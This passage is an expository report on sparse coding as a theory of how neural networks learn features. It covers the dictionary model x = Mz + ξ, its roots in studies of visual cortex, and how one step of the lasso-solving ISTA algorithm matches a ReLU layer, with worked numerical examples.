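# Sparse coding as a model of feature learning in neural networks

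## The sparse coding model and the question it is meant to answer

Sparse coding describes each observation in a dataset as the sum of a few patterns from a large shared set, plus some noise. Under this model, a small patch of a photograph contains two or three of the hundreds of edges that could have appeared there. Neuroscientists proposed the idea in the 1990s as an account of vision. Machine learning theorists have since used it to study neural networks, by assuming that data follow the model and proving theorems about what a small network learns from such data. They want to explain how training turns a network with random weights into one whose internal units pick out useful patterns.

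### Neurons, layers and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. A neuron takes an input x, a list of n numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a number b, called the bias. The result is ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where w is the list of weights and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products, called the inner product. The inner product is large when x and w point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

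The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to this result. In the theory of feature learning, this function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of these units could match or beat the smoother alternatives of the time, and stressed that their outputs contain exact zeros. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the neuron is active on an input if its activation is not zero.

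A hidden layer is a set of m neurons that all receive the same input and pass their activations on to a later stage. Most of the networks in this theory have only one hidden layer, and they compute

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₘ ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ),

where the aᵢ are output weights. If the task is to sort inputs into two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of f(x) is the network's prediction.

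Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is close to zero when f(x) is large and has the right sign, and grows when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent computes how the average loss over the training examples would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a hidden neuron the calculation comes out simply. If neuron i is active on the example (x, y), that example pushes its weights wᵢ by an amount proportional to

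aᵢ y x / (1 + exp(y f(x))),

and if the neuron is inactive the example leaves wᵢ alone. So each step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, and what a neuron ends up detecting depends on what those inputs have in common. Theorists call the direction of wᵢ the neuron's feature, and feature learning is the movement of these directions, during training, towards ones that reflect the structure of the data.

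### Two kinds of theory that leave features unexplained

Trained networks do find useful features. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) followed the first layer of three image-recognition networks as they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the start, the inner products between weights and image patches had a nearly Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, the distribution became sharply non-Gaussian. In AlexNet, the network whose weights the paper shows, small striped patterns that detect edges formed at the same time. Principal component analysis, which uses only the variances and covariances of the pixels, instead produces waves that extend across the whole patch, so covariances alone do not account for the edge detectors.

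Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) point out in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* that most theory has nonetheless assumed Gaussian inputs. The assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance. In the isotropic case, where the variance is the same in every direction, rotating the data about its mean leaves the distribution unchanged. Such data contain no edges or other features that a neuron could find from the inputs alone.

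Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied how the structure of the inputs affects feature learning in a case simple enough to solve exactly. They trained a deep linear network for one gradient step and fitted a regularised regression on the resulting features. On isotropic inputs, no setting of the method beat the best regression on the untrained features. When they stretched the data along one direction, the learned features could do better, provided that the stretch was strong enough and the direction sufficiently relevant to the target. The stretched inputs were still Gaussian, so the Gaussian assumption is a problem to the extent that it removes structure. Feature learning is still possible on isotropic data. An earlier one-step analysis by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, on which Bhandarkar and Hanin build, shows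 that a network with a nonlinearity can learn a useful direction from the labels. In that case the labels supply all the structure, whereas photographs have plenty of structure even without labels.

Another large body of theory is about fixed-feature methods, in which the features are chosen before training, perhaps at random, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one. Freezing a network's hidden weights and training only the output weights aᵢ turns it into such a method. The problem becomes ordinary linear regression, which is very well understood, but the hidden layer learns nothing.

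The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is a subtler fixed-feature model, which comes from linearising a network around its initial weights. Write θ for all the weights and biases together and θ₀ for their random starting values. As long as θ stays near θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩,

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. This gradient acts as a feature vector for x, and the random start fixes it before training begins. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩, and it measures how strongly a training step that corrects the output at x also shifts the output at x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), the paper that introduced the idea, contains a proof that in the limit of infinitely wide layers the kernel stays constant throughout training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,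 a monograph on deep learning theory, explains why this can happen: under the right scaling, very small movements of the weights add up to a large change in the predictions, so the network fits its data while remaining close to where it started.

The neural tangent kernel gave theorists some of their first guarantees that gradient descent can fit a training set despite the network's nonlinearity, but it explains little about how networks learn features. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe it as "merely linear regression over prescribed feature map". Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, complained that most existing work either assumed spherical Gaussian inputs or linearised the network, so that its features stayed at their random starting point. They wanted data that contained patterns but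 was still simple enough to prove how gradient descent finds them from random initial weights.

### The equation x = Mz + ξ

Their choice was the sparse coding model, which has one equation:

x = Mz + ξ.

- x is the input, a vector of n numbers. The learner sees x, and in supervised tasks a label, and nothing else.
- M is the dictionary, a matrix with n rows and d columns. Each column Mⱼ is an atom: one pattern, of the same size as an input. All inputs share the same dictionary.
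- z is the sparse code, a vector of d numbers of which only k are nonzero, with k much smaller than d. The entry zⱼ gives the strength of atom j in this input, and is zero if the atom is absent.
- ξ, the Greek letter xi, is dense noise. It spreads over all directions and belongs to no atom.

The product Mz is the sum z₁M₁ + … + z_d M_d, in which all but k terms are zero. In *Representation Learning*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019) compare this to describing a thing with a few words from a dictionary. They also compare the model with factor analysis, an older statistical method with an equation of the same form. Factor analysis might explain test scores by a few hidden abilities, for example. It usually has fewer factors than measurements, and every factor contributes to every observation. In sparse coding, there can be more atoms than input dimensions (d greater than n, an overcomplete dictionary),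 and different inputs use different atoms. One image patch may need atoms 3 and 71, while the next needs atom 240.

If the dictionary M is known, the task is to find z for a given x. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) distinguishes this task, sparse recovery, from the usually harder one of dictionary learning, where both M and the codes are unknown. A network trained on sparse coding data isn't given M either, but it is trained to lower a classification loss, not to recover M. In Allen-Zhu and Li's version, the label is y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩), where w* is a fixed hidden vector that weights each atom toward one class or the other. Papers differ in their assumptions about the distributions of z and ξ and the geometry of M.

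### A worked example in four dimensions

Take n = d = 4 and let the atoms be

M₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
M₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)
M₃ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
M₄ = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

Each atom has length 1, and any two are at right angles. Suppose that only the first atom is active, with strength 1, so z = (1, 0, 0, 0), and that the noise is ξ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The input is then x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7), which does not obviously come from a single pattern.

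We can build a layer of four neurons whose weight vectors are the four atoms, and compare a bias of zero with a bias of −0.5.

| Neuron's weights | Inner product with x | Activation, bias 0 | Activation, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| M₂ | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| M₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| M₄ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With no bias, noise activates the neurons for M₃ and M₄ even though their atoms are absent. With the bias at −0.5, only the neuron for M₁ is active. If the input were noise alone, its inner product with M₁ would be 0.1, and this neuron would be inactive too. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) calls such a neuron a threshold neuron and studies data much like these, with one active atom and Gaussian noise.

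The threshold lowers the active neuron's output to 0.6 when the true strength is 1, and an atom of strength 0.3 would produce no output. The bias therefore has to set the threshold above the noise but below the weakest signal worth detecting. The neuron would also output zero if the atom's strength were −1, so Allen-Zhu and Li pair each neuron with a second one that has weights −w.

The noise need not be small overall, though the four-dimensional example does not show this. Let n = d = 10,000, keep the atoms at right angles, and add Gaussian noise of length about 10, ten times the length of the signal from one atom of strength 1. The noise spreads over 10,000 directions, so its typical inner product with any single atom is only 0.1. In more than 99% of inputs, it will push none of the 10,000 neurons past a threshold of 0.5. Now suppose a linear classifier gives each atom a weight of +1 or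 −1. It sums the weighted inner products with all 10,000 atoms, noise included, and the accumulated noise has a typical size of 10 against a signal of 1. Allen-Zhu and Li use this argument to show why a network needs its nonlinearity on such data even though the label is a linear function of the code. The argument requires the network's weights to point along the atoms and its biases to be negative enough. The example set both by hand, but a real network has to learn them in training.

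### Three things called sparse

Researchers use the word "sparse" for three properties that are easy to confuse. A network has sparse weights when most of its weights are zero, usually because an engineer has pruned the less useful ones to save computation. Those zeros stay in the same places for every input. A layer has sparse activations when few of its neurons are active on a given input, and which ones are active varies with the input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of ways to make networks cheaper to run, calls these two properties model sparsity and ephemeral sparsity. The equation x = Mz + ξ describes the third property, having a sparse code. A vector has a sparse code when few atoms combine to make it, and the vector itself may have no zero entries.

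The noiseless input M₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is one of the atoms above, so its code has one nonzero entry. In a layer of four neurons with zero bias, each of which copies one coordinate, the activations are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so every neuron is active. In a layer whose weights are the atoms, with bias −0.5, the activations are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. A sparse code in the input therefore does not imply that few neurons will be active. Sparse weights are also neither sufficient nor necessary for sparse activations, since the copying layer has only 4 nonzero weights out of 16 but all its neurons are active, while the other layer has 16 nonzero weights and one active neuron.

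A layer can also output many zeros without using a sparse code. Glorot and colleagues noted that about half the hidden units in a ReLU network output exact zeros straight after random initialisation. This happens because a neuron with no bias and random weights distributed symmetrically around zero is as likely to receive a negative total as a positive one, even if the input is Gaussian noise with no atoms in it. The presence or absence of zeros in a layer is therefore weak evidence about whether the layer uses a sparse code. Measurements of how many neurons are active in a trained network are relevant to the sparse coding model only with a further argument about what those neurons represent.

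### What "model" means here

The sparse coding model is a model in the older scientific sense, a simplified description of data about which one can prove theorems, rather than a trained network, which is what "model" usually means in AI. Because the theorist chooses the dictionary, they can compare each neuron's weights with each atom after training and state exactly what the neuron has learned. For instance, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent from random weights leaves many neurons with weights that consist mostly of a single atom. Nobody can check such a statement directly on photographs, because their true dictionary, if one exists, is unknown.

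The model is convenient, but it comes with assumptions. In their proof, Allen-Zhu and Li hold the output weights fixed and raise the thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them by gradient descent. They use the model as a "bridging tool" to study a question about training, and say they are not trying to show that networks can do sparse coding. Wen and Li call the model provisional. Zhao asks for the same attitude towards deep learning theory in general, because a theorem can be correct within its assumptions and still leave out the phenomenon it was meant to explain. For example, a convergence proof for nearly fixed features doesn't explain how features form.

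The value of a theorem about x = Mz + ξ depends on whether the model resembles real networks, whose inputs and internal activations were not generated from a dictionary. It also depends on what the model has explained about training that models with Gaussian inputs and fixed features could not.

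## Sparse codes for natural images and the visual cortex

The idea behind sparse coding is older than the model. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) argued that the anatomy of the senses can't be understood without some idea of its purpose, just as a wing would be mystifying to someone who didn't know that birds fly. He suggested that each relay between the sense organs and the cortex recodes its messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. If the goal is to save nerve impulses, the relay should use few impulses for common inputs and reserve outputs with many impulses for rare ones.

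In a short interval, each of two input fibres either carries an impulse or does not, which makes four possible messages. Two output fibres also have four possible states, so there are 24 ways to pair messages with outputs one-to-one, all of which preserve the information. The codes that use the fewest impulses on average represent the most common message by silence in both output fibres and the rarest by an impulse in both.

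Barlow also noted that the cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and that spreading the same information over more cells takes fewer impulses in total. This led him to speculate, "for entertainment only", that a very few active cells, perhaps only one, might represent a whole scene. In 1972 he proposed more firmly that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. He later decided, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, that he had over-emphasised compression and economy in neuron numbers, but not the importance of redundancy.

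Saving impulses does not determine which patterns the active cells should represent. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, studied the statistics of natural scenes to answer this. He contrasted compact codes, which describe an image with as few units as possible, with what he called sparse distributed codes. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of units. Each unit responds equally often over many images, but any one image activates only a few. The responses should therefore have high kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth power of each response's distance from the mean, which is large when a unit's response is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. For 55 calibrated natural scenes, kurtosis was highest when the units' bandwidths (the range of spatial frequencies each one responds to) matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

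### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Sparse coding is most successful at explaining the simple cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual field where a stimulus affects its firing, together with the arrangement of light and dark that excites it. The receptive fields of simple cells are localised (covering a small region), oriented (responding most to edges at a certain angle) and band-pass (responding to detail within a limited range of sizes). *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that training on natural images could produce a full set of filters with all three properties, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

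They treated each image patch x as a sum of atoms and looked for the dictionary M and codes z that minimise

E = ‖x − Mz‖² + λ [S(z₁/σ) + … + S(z_d/σ)].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its importance and σ its scale. Olshausen and Field tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) for S(u), with similar results. All three penalise activity more when it is spread across entries. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same sum of squares, but with S(u) = |u| and σ = 1, S sums to 1 for the first and 1.42 for the second. If the noise ξ is Gaussian and the entries of z are independent with a distribution that peaks at zero and has heavy tails, the code that minimises E is also the most probable one given x.

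Learning alternates between two steps:

1. Hold M fixed and find the code z that minimises E for each patch.
2. Hold the codes fixed and move each atom Mⱼ by a small multiple of the average of zⱼ(x − Mz).

Each active atom moves towards the difference x − Mz, which is the part of the patch that the current code fails to reconstruct. In a classifier, by contrast, a hidden neuron's weights change by multiples of the whole input. Training must also constrain the atoms' lengths, because doubling every atom and halving every code would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each atom to keep the variance of its coefficient constant.

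Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images built from known sparse components, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the components. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They had filtered the photographs to keep coarse variation in brightness from dominating the error and to remove the finest detail. The atoms started from random values and settled after about 400,000 patches. All were localised, oriented and band-pass except a few low-frequency atoms that covered a larger area. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 to 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

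This dictionary had fewer atoms (d = 192) than pixels (n = 256). In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with more atoms than effective input dimensions. The atoms in such a dictionary overlap, and the penalty limits activity to those needed to represent a given patch. A unit's response therefore depends on which other atoms could represent the same patch, and is no longer a purely linear function of the input. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might account for the weak non-linearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

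The codes in these experiments are sparse in a looser sense than theorists usually assume. The penalty log(1 + u²) is flat at zero, so it shrinks small coefficients without making them exactly zero. A model with exactly k active atoms idealises a coefficient distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

### Why principal components miss the edges

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance using only the covariance matrix, which does not determine the dictionary. If we ignore the noise and assume that the entries of z are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance of x is MMᵀ. For any rotation R, the dictionary MR gives the same covariance, since MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ. If the atoms are orthonormal and there are as many as input dimensions, MMᵀ is the identity matrix, which is also the covariance of white Gaussian noise. Sparsity can distinguish these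 dictionaries because, although MR reproduces x with the code Rᵀz, a typical rotation turns a code with one nonzero entry into one with many.

When applied to photographs, PCA discards information such as the position of edges. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a sharp edge appears where the phases of these waves line up. Correlations between pairs of pixels determine the strength of each wave but not its phase. Olshausen and Field found that images with randomised phases, which look like cloudy noise, had principal components that looked identical to those of natural scenes.

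*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), a companion paper, makes the same point with a picture of squiggly lines. A new image synthesised to match the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels did not contain the lines. An image that matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks did, even though each block covers a much smaller area.

### Sparse responses in monkey cortex

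Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, tested whether V1 responds sparsely to natural scenes, which the resemblance between atoms and receptive fields does not show. They recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques while showing them films of what would fall in and around a neuron's receptive field as an animal's gaze moved across a photograph. The smallest image patches covered only the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus on its own makes the cell fire. The largest were four times as wide and included the surrounding area, where stimuli can modify the response.

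If a neuron's response to frame t is rₜ, and the film has T frames, the measure of sparseness was

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/T), where A = (Σrₜ/T)² / (Σrₜ²/T).

S is 0% for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 100% for one that responds to only one frame. The table gives S averaged over neurons, the same average after pooling responses within each simulated fixation, and the kurtosis of responses across all cells and stimuli.

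| Patch width (receptive-field diameters) | Sparseness | Sparseness, pooled by fixation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

Responses became sparser as more of the scene came into view. They also became less similar between neurons. When each neuron's responses over a film are treated as a vector, the average angle between two neurons' vectors rose from 51° to 67°. The surroundings suppressed responses in about 4.5 frames for every frame in which they enhanced them.

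The increase in sparseness is more impressive than its level. For a neuron that is either off or firing at one fixed rate, A is the fraction of frames in which it fires, so a sparseness of 62% corresponds to firing in 38% of frames. This is much denser than a code with a handful of active atoms out of hundreds. The pooled figures are lower still, because part of the measured sparseness came from brief bursts at the start of each fixation. Vinje and Gallant also showed random sequences of striped gratings to 22 neurons and found that sparseness did not differ significantly from that for natural films. V1 may therefore respond sparsely to anything with oriented structure, whether or not it resembles a natural scene.

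### How much the resemblance proves

Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, also learns edge-like filters resembling those of simple cells when trained on natural images. Olshausen and Field expected this, and conjectured that an independent code for natural scenes would also be sparse. The form of ICA that Xie and colleagues describe assumes as many components as input dimensions and no noise. If its components have a heavy-tailed distribution, it is the same as sparse coding with d = n and the noise removed. The similarity between the two methods' filters is good evidence that natural images contain heavy-tailed, edge-like structure, but weak evidence that the brain optimises sparsity in particular.

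The match to measured receptive fields is also only partial. The atoms learned in 1996 had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 in simple cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports that Dario Ringach compared macaque receptive fields with ICA filters and found important differences in structure. Some of the mismatch may come from the particular algorithm. The sparse coding network in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* instead uses spiking units and learning rules that need only information available at each synapse, and it accounts for the diverse shapes of simple-cell receptive fields.

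A more demanding test of sparse coding is whether abnormal visual input changes a model's receptive fields in the same way as an animal's. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six kinds of abnormal visual input that experimenters had imposed on growing animals. The models reproduced the observed changes in receptive fields in every condition. All three did about equally well, so the results support sparse coding in general but do not favour any one version of it.

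Physiologists still disagree about how sparse V1 is, partly because they measure different things. Lifetime sparseness describes how few stimuli excite a given neuron, and population sparseness describes how few neurons a given stimulus excites. The sparseness in the model x = Mz + ξ is population sparseness, but an electrode that records one cell at a time measures lifetime sparseness. Electrode recordings also tend to miss cells that rarely fire. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) imaged many neurons at once in awake monkeys and made what they describe as the first direct measurement of population sparseness. Their "super-sparse" result applies only to the upper layers of V1.

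*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reads the literature the opposite way, describing visual neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". It says that lifetime sparseness in V1 is moderate, varies widely between neighbouring cells, and does not increase from V1 to V4, a later visual area. According to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (2013), the increase in sparseness with larger natural stimuli may be specific to excitatory neurons, since one study had found the opposite in inhibitory ones. Experimenters have seen the increase in both monkeys and cats, and it is better supported than any single figure for how sparse the cortex is.

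### Colour, and the later stages of vision

Recent work has applied sparse coding to colour. People perceive red, green, blue and yellow as pure, whereas orange looks like a mixture, and no colour looks both red and green. Neurons early in the visual pathway compare signals from the eye's three cone types, but the axes of these comparisons do not align with the four pure hues. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, simulated cone responses to 503 natural images, which gave more than 100 million points in three dimensions. PCA on these points recovered the known cone comparisons. They then rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, which removed the structure that PCA can detect, and fitted a sparse coding model with non-negative coefficients.

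With six atoms, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. It reconstructed the data with less error and less total activity than two other sets of six colours, and rotating its four hues away from their learned positions made the fit worse. The red and green coefficients were never active together, nor were blue and yellow, although nothing in the objective requires this. When Belsten and colleagues replaced the search for the best code with a single linear projection and a rectifier, these pairs were no longer mutually exclusive, even with the same six atoms. The exclusivity also reveals a flaw in the model, which assumes that the coefficients are independent.

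Belsten and colleagues chose to use six atoms. Five gave only three hues, and eight added a violet. They claim a broad correspondence with human hues, which vary between observers, and leave open whether any single neuron is tuned to these colours. They propose a way to test whether people have learned the statistics of natural colour. If they have, their judgements of a faint or uncertain colour should be biased towards common colours.

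It is less clear that sparsity is the right objective beyond V1. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network with no sparsity penalty. Each layer applies fixed edge-like filters and a rectifier, then compresses the result with PCA. They trained the network on 10,000 unlabelled images and asked people to match groups of images that strongly activated the same unit in the last layer. People chose correctly 87% of the time for this network, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on about a million labelled images. Even with 1,000 training images, the network's features predicted activity in human visual cortex much better than untrained features.

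PCA can succeed here because the edge detectors are already in place, and sparse coding first made its mark by explaining those detectors. Passi and colleagues also cite Gunther Heidemann's finding that the principal components of image patches with faded borders can span edge-like filters. Some combination of the components would therefore produce these filters, but the covariance does not determine which one. For the later layers, the PCA account predicts that exposure to new images alone will shift the visual system towards their most variable features, perhaps within minutes or hours. Sparse coding would instead predict a shift towards features that are rare but strong, so images in which these differ from the most variable features could distinguish the two accounts.

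## Recovering a sparse code, and why the method resembles a ReLU layer

Olshausen and Field's learning procedure must find a good code for every image patch before it can adjust the dictionary. Engineers in signal processing face the same problem when they denoise or compress a signal x. They know the dictionary M and want a sparse z with x ≈ Mz. One step of their standard algorithm is the same computation as a layer of ReLU neurons.

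### Finding the sparsest code

Suppose first that there is no noise. With an overcomplete dictionary, Mz = x typically has infinitely many solutions, and we want the one with the fewest nonzero entries. We could try every set of k atoms and check whether some combination of them equals x, but with d = 512 and k = 10 there are about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, chooses atoms one at a time. It keeps track of a residual r, the part of the input that the code does not yet account for, which starts out equal to x. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

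1. Find the atom Mⱼ whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value.
2. Add that inner product to zⱼ.
3. Subtract the atom's new contribution from r.

A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares after each choice. Both methods are greedy, so they may begin with an atom that is absent from the input but overlaps with several that are present.

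Basis pursuit avoids step-by-step choices by changing the objective. Instead of counting nonzero entries, it minimises the l1 norm, |z₁| + … + |z_d|, subject to Mz = x. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the input contains noise, an exact fit is undesirable, and the usual replacement is the lasso, also called basis pursuit denoising, which minimises

½‖x − Mz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_d|).

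Apart from constants, this is Olshausen and Field's objective with the penalty S(u) = |u|.

The l1 norm produces exact zeros because its slope does not fade near zero. Take a single coefficient z that should match a value u, and set λ = 0.1. Minimising ½(u − z)² + λ|z| gives z = 0 whenever u is between −0.1 and 0.1, because moving z away from zero would cost more in penalty than it saved in error. With the squared penalty ½λz², the solution is u/1.1, which is smaller than u but never zero unless u is. The l1 norm also prefers one well-matched atom to several poorly matched ones. Consider three atoms in two dimensions,

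M₁ = (1, 0), M₂ = (0, 1), M₃ = (0.6, 0.8),

and the input x = (1.2, 1.6). This input is 2M₃, with an l1 norm of 2, but it is also 1.2M₁ + 1.6M₂, with an l1 norm of 2.8. Basis pursuit chooses the first code.

### When the sparsest code is unique

None of these methods can recover the code that generated x if another equally sparse code also produces x. For example, the input (1, 1) equals both M₁ + M₂ and 0.25M₁ + 1.25M₃, so the input alone doesn't determine which pair generated it.

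Whether this can happen depends on how much the atoms overlap. The coherence μ of a dictionary of unit-length atoms is the largest value of |⟨Mᵢ, Mⱼ⟩| over all pairs of different atoms. As Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, recount, a code with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, suppose two different codes, each satisfying the bound, give the same x. Their difference u satisfies Mu = 0 and has s nonzero entries, where s < 1 + 1/μ. Let uⱼ be the largest entry of u in absolute value. Taking the inner product of Mu = 0 with Mⱼ shows that uⱼ must cancel the contributions of the other s − 1 entries, each of which is at most μ|uⱼ| in absolute value. So |uⱼ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|uⱼ|, which gives s ≥ 1 + 1/μ and contradicts s < 1 + 1/μ.

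Under the same bound, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both find the sparsest code. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Feng and Zhou, 2024) extends the result for the l1 norm to a chain of dictionaries, in which each code is a sparse combination of atoms from the next dictionary.

In the two-dimensional example μ = 0.8, so the bound is 1.125. It covers codes with one active atom and rightly excludes codes with two, as the input (1, 1) showed. In higher dimensions the bound is restrictive. A dictionary with n = 256 and d = 512 can't have a coherence below about 0.044, so the bound never guarantees recovery of more than 11 active atoms. However, this is a worst-case guarantee, and Papyan and colleagues note that sharper descriptions of the dictionary give better guarantees.

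### From the lasso to a ReLU layer

The lasso has no closed-form solution in general, but a simple iteration solves it. Assume that the entries of z are non-negative. This loses no generality, because a negative coefficient on Mⱼ is a positive coefficient on −Mⱼ, and we can add the negated atoms to the dictionary. The objective is then

½‖x − Mz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_d), with every zⱼ ≥ 0.

A gradient step of size η on the squared error alone would move z to

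v = z + ηMᵀ(x − Mz).

To include the penalty, the algorithm looks for the non-negative code z′ that minimises ½‖z′ − v‖² + ηλ(z′₁ + … + z′_d). This problem separates into one small problem per coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives z′ⱼ = vⱼ − ηλ, and if that is negative the best allowed value is zero. The update is therefore

z ← ReLU(z + ηMᵀ(x − Mz) − ηλ).

This is the non-negative form of the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It converges to a solution of the lasso if η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM.

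Now start from z = 0 and take one step with η = 1. The result is

z = ReLU(Mᵀx − λ),

which is a layer of d ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are the atoms and whose biases are all −λ. The threshold neurons in the four-dimensional example at the start of this report computed exactly this.

Papyan and colleagues connected sparse coding to deep convolutional networks, whose neurons apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They assume that an image has a sparse code over one dictionary, that this code has a sparse code over a second dictionary, and so on. Estimating the codes in order, with one thresholding step each, is then the same computation as running the network. They prove that the estimates stay close to the true codes if each code is sparse enough in every local region, and that a small disturbance of the input causes a bounded error.

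The result takes the weights as given, which limits what it explains. Any ReLU layer with negative biases is formally one thresholding step for the dictionary made of its own weight vectors. But the step recovers a meaningful code only if the layer's inputs are sparse combinations of those vectors, which the algebra can't establish. Bowren (2021) found the connection independently in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, after accidentally assuming that the atoms were orthogonal, and points out that the interpretation fails for neurons with positive biases. A positive bias corresponds to a negative λ, which would reward activity instead of penalising it, and biases close to zero impose hardly any sparsity.

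### Where one layer falls short

If the atoms are at right angles, one step is enough. MᵀM is then the identity matrix, and the squared error equals a constant plus the sum of (zⱼ − ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩)². Each coefficient can be chosen independently, so a single ReLU layer solves the lasso exactly.

With overlapping atoms it may not. Return to the three atoms above, with x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.1. The inner products with the atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so one ReLU layer gives

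z = (1.1, 1.5, 1.9).

All three units are active, although the input contains only the third atom. The reconstruction Mz = (2.24, 3.02) is also poor. It is nearly twice x because the units represent the same signal twice.

The lasso solution is (0, 0, 1.9). We can check this using the residual, x − 1.9M₃ = (0.06, 0.08), whose inner products with the atoms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. The first two are below λ, so activating either of those units would increase the penalty more than it reduced the squared error. The third equals λ, so changing the third coefficient slightly in either direction would not lower the objective. The coefficient is 1.9 instead of the true 2 because the penalty shrinks it. Once the algorithm has identified the active atoms, a least-squares fit to those atoms alone removes the shrinkage.

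Iterating slowly reaches the solution. Here L = 2, so η = 1 is too large, and the second step would overshoot to (0, 0, 0.04). With η = 0.5, the code changes as follows.

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

We can see what the extra steps do by rearranging the update as

z ← ReLU(ηMᵀx + (I − ηMᵀM)z − ηλ).

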